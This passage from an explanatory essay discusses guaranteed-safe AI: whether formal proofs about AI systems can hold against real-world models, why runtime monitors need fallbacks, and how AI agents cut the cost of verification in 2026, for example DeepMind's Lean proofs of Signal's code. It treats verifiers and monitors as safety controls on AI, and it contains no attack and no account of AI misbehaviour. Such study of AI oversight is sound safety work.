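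Both sides accept that a proof holds relative to a model. Their main disagreement is whether a model can be loose enough to include what really happens and still tight enough to prove anything. This is possible for the ball, though JuliaReach needed a very fine grid. But a model loose enough to include a new molecule's real effects on the human body would also include a harmful outcome for almost every molecule, so the verifier would reject almost all of them.

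Monitors don't resolve this, because they need a fallback. A car can brake, but nobody can recall a released pathogen. Dalrymple and colleagues' argument is therefore stronger for AI systems with narrow tasks and well-understood plants, and Dickson's is stronger for systems that act in the world at large. Limiting AI to narrow tasks would avoid Dickson's objection, but it wouldn't protect against systems that other people run without such limits.

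### Cheaper proofs since 2026

Another old objection to verification was the amount of work it takes. The original proof of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took about 20 person-years. According to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), re-verifying the kernel after adding a single feature took about another person-year. *please measure verification burden*, a post on LessWrong, warns that an AI safety scheme can fail either by assuming that proofs take little work or by leaving them out because they seem to take too much.

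In 2026 AI systems changed how much work verification takes. On 10 November, Google DeepMind announced that its agents had verified core parts of the code behind Signal's encryption, which also protects WhatsApp. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) quotes Pushmeet Kohli and Swarat Chaudhuri's announcement, which says that the work took four weeks and would normally take expert teams years. People and AI models wrote the specifications together, and human experts reviewed every one.

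The agents then produced about 6.5 million lines of Lean. Of these, 1.2 million concern the protocol, and 5.3 million show, instruction by instruction, that the compiled program behaves as described. As a test, the researchers reintroduced two bugs that had already been fixed, and both times the system proved the resulting code insecure.

Other projects show the same trend:

- The developers of *SafeJIT* (2026) verified 6,500 lines of C with about 485,000 lines of Lean.
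- *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) puts the cost of agent-written proofs at a few dollars per line of code.
- A prover called EasyProver settled 597 of 600 tasks in a benchmark for code verification, as reported in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026). In nine of them, it proved that the statement was false.

Those nine show that specifications contain mistakes too. The DeepMind researchers came to a similar conclusion. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* quotes their paper: "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove". Most of their effort went into specifications. Libnanews' *Signal* reports that readers still have to trust about 26,000 lines of specification and machine description, and that the proof takes the low-level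 cryptographic components as given. According to Infobae's *Google DeepMind usó IA para verificar matemáticamente la seguridad del cifrado* (2026), Chaudhuri told Wired that the team doesn't want AI to generate both the goals and the proofs without control. The same concern arose with the Uppaal assistant.

Even software proofs depend on a model of the software's environment. *Pre-QED* (2026) describes a project called OSS-Verify, whose proofs of about 600,000 lines need almost no manual review. The proofs cover all inputs below 64 MB and every response of the modelled operating system, but only the library calls in an existing test program. *Pre-QED* questions whether such test programs are a good environment for verification.

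Still, software has a great advantage over a physical plant because a processor has a published instruction set, which its manufacturer designs each chip to follow. No such document exists for a wet road or a pedestrian. None of these 2026 proofs concerns a physical plant, and a longer Lean proof would not show whether a real ball's β stays between 0.85 and 0.97. Someone has to measure β on the real ball, and again when the ball wears out.

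Proofs that take less effort to produce should still help with parts of this work. Agents could search for the invariants that KeYmaera X doesn't find automatically, or prove that a shield's compiled code matches its table. For the guaranteed-safe-AI proposal, the progress so far strengthens the verifier much more than the world model. It answers the objection that proofs take too much effort, but not Dickson's main objection, which was about the physical world.
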